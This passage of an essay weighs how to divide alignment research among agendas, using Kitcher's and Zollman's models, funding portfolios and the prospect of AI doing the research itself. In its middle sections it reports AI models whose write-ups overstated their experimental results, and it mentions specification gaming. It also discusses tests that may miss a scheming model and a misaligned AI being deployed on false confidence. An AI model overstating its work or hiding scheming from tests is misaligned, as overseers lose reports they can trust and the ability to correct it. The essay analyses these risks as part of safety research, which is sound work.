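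Kitcher's model has N researchers and two methods, only one of which can work. If n people use a method, its chance of success is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the most that any number of people could achieve and k measures how quickly extra people help. The best number to put on the more promising method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k.

Suppose that the favourite has p = 40%, the other method has p = 10%, and k = 0.1, so that seven people achieve about half of what a method has to offer:

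| Researchers | On the favourite | On the other method | Chance of success | Chance if all use the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 20 | 17 | 3 | 35.3% | 34.6% |
| 60 | 37 | 23 | 48% | 40% |

If a field has fewer than about 14 people, they should all work on the favourite agenda. In a large field, the favourite already has so many researchers that one more hardly helps. This argument for keeping minority agendas in alignment is therefore stronger now than it was when the field had only a few dozen people.

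The result changes if a method needs a critical mass of researchers. In another version of Kitcher's model, a method that needs ten people to reach its full potential achieves about 3% of that potential with one person and half with five. Leaving one researcher on each unpopular agenda could then waste all of those researchers' effort, and the field would do better to staff a few agendas properly.

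Kitcher doesn't think Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it is enough to justify dividing researchers between a stronger theory and a weaker one, because someone who only wants to find the truth personally should pursue the better theory as well as accept it. Working on the weaker theory makes sense as a contribution to what the whole community will learn. Ambition can also lead people to work on the weaker theory, because when fewer people are working on it, each has a better chance of getting the credit if it succeeds.

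The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who choose the method that currently looks best and learn from one another's results. He found that groups with fewer lines of communication were sometimes more likely to reach the truth, according to *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). In a closely connected group, a run of unlucky results can lead everyone to abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would show it is better. But the diversity of methods has to be temporary, because scientists who share little and are also very stubborn may never agree.

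Zollman's historical example was the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which doctors supposedly abandoned after a large, misleading study in 1954. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language literature from the decade before the study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the theory. The case therefore doesn't show that sharing the study's results led researchers to abandon it. Alignment researchers would be rash to share less because of Zollman's simulations, especially since funders can protect minority agendas directly.

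OpenAI gave about £5.6 million to The Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that "uncorrelated" work outside the laboratories becomes especially important if the dominant methods don't scale. Irving's organisation Resolution describes its research as a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail", and says that safety research at AI companies has collapsed into too few bets. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is a base amount and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The money is for progress or for evidence of why alignment is hard, so the researchers can produce useful results even if their approach fails.

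A portfolio is valuable only if its agendas can fail for different reasons. Ten independent agendas with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If the same obstacle would defeat all ten, the chance could be as low as 10%. Obfuscated arguments might affect every method in which AI models help people judge stronger models, so a second agenda of that type adds less to the chance of success than an independent agenda with the same odds. ARC's agenda has serious problems too, but most of them differ from the problems those methods face.

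### Working on a method and relying on it

A 10% chance that a method will work may be enough to justify researching it, but it is far too low to justify relying on the method in a system whose failure could be catastrophic. If failure would be 1,000 times as bad as success would be good, relying on the method makes sense only if the probability that it works is above 99.9%.

Mistakes are also harder to correct after deployment. A research group that pursues a bad idea loses time, but later work may expose the error, as experiments eventually did for the luminiferous aether, the medium nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that alignment lacks a safe feedback loop of this kind. An overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone notices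 the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues also explain how a large body of good research can give false confidence. Suppose ten papers each find no sign that a model is scheming, and each has a 20% chance of missing it. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten would miss it would be about 1 in 10 million. But if all ten rest on one assumption about how models behave, and there is a 5% chance that the assumption is false and hides the scheming from every test, the chance is at least 5%, no matter how many more papers rely on the same assumption.

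A group needs only a plausible way around an unanswered counterexample to keep researching a method. Developers need strong evidence before they rely on that method where failure would be catastrophic. The evidence must show that the counterexample can't arise in their system, or that another safeguard without the same weakness would catch it. For example, a debate protocol that can't handle unstable arguments could still help people find bugs in ordinary software, where tests and users will expose many of the protocol's mistakes. If the winning side in a debate argued that a new model is safe, developers would need much more evidence before relying on that result.

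A company that has spent years on a method and has nothing better may be tempted to use it when a deadline arrives. The lack of an alternative may justify more research or a delay, but it doesn't make the method safer.

### When AI does the research

All of these rates come from a period when people did the research, and that period may be ending. AI proofs settled Valiant's conjecture in November 2026, and Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* reports a linear-time deterministic algorithm for finding a network's minimum spanning tree (the lowest-weight set of links that connects every point), a problem that had been open for decades. The three computer scientists who posted the algorithm wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". A month earlier, OpenAI published solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*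 (2026), it had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The published results cover about 9% of those, compared with Hisano and Sornette's rate of about 1% a year. The comparison is loose, because progress isn't always a proof and the two sets of problems differ.

AI has done less well at inventing methods. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it had asked models to find a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both write-ups overstated the results. In a similar test by the AI company Prime Intellect, models differed greatly in how well they chose, ran and interpreted experiments, but none produced a fundamentally new method.

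The abilities are changing quickly, though. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made marginal changes, such as shortening the training schedule, while Claude Fable added innovations to a stronger existing solution.

If an agenda's missing step is a precisely stated conjecture, AI may already be able to prove it much faster than people could. If nobody knows what to conjecture, the old rates may still be a fair guide. Resolution says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models don't yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. It proposes using theory to filter out false progress, on the view that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but says automation may not work in time.

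Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, give reasons for that doubt. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a stated result, from fuzzy ones with no clear standard of success. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice, and copies of one model may make the same mistakes. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) is more hopeful about experimental alignment work because it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. But deciding which research directions deserve more resources is one of the fuzzy tasks that Bowkis and colleagues consider hard to supervise. An AI could therefore speed up every proof in an agenda and still give bad advice about whether to continue it.

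The earlier calculation shows how much AI could help by speeding up research. After five empty years, the first row of the table gave a 9% chance that the step exists and a 4% chance of finding it in the next two years. If AI makes the search five times faster, the chance of finding it rises to about 8%. It can't rise above 9%, because a faster search can't find a step that doesn't exist. For the much harder problem in the third row, the same speed-up raises the chance of finding the step from about 2% to 10%. Therefore, agendas that people dropped because they were slow gain the most from AI.

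Failure also becomes more informative. A year of unsuccessful searching at five times the speed would reduce the 9% to about 2%, which would normally take five more years. But if AI brings the deadline forward from five years away to one, the group gets no more searching done in total than it would have without AI. AI also speeds up rival agendas, so the alternatives may improve as much as the agenda itself.

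Christiano expects AI to help, but not enough to make preparation irrelevant, which is a reason not to wait for later models to do the work. He expects this partly because AI's conceptual research may remain "slop" optimised to look good in the short term. Meanwhile, ARC is hiring someone to lead the automation of its own work.

Cheaper research also makes stopping less final. A group that closes an agenda can publish the exact statement it failed to prove, the counterexample and its failed attempts. Anyone can then give the problem to each new model, paying only for the computing. This would work for the open conjectures behind debate and for parts of ARC's agenda. It would be much harder for MIRI's 2017 research, most of which remains private.
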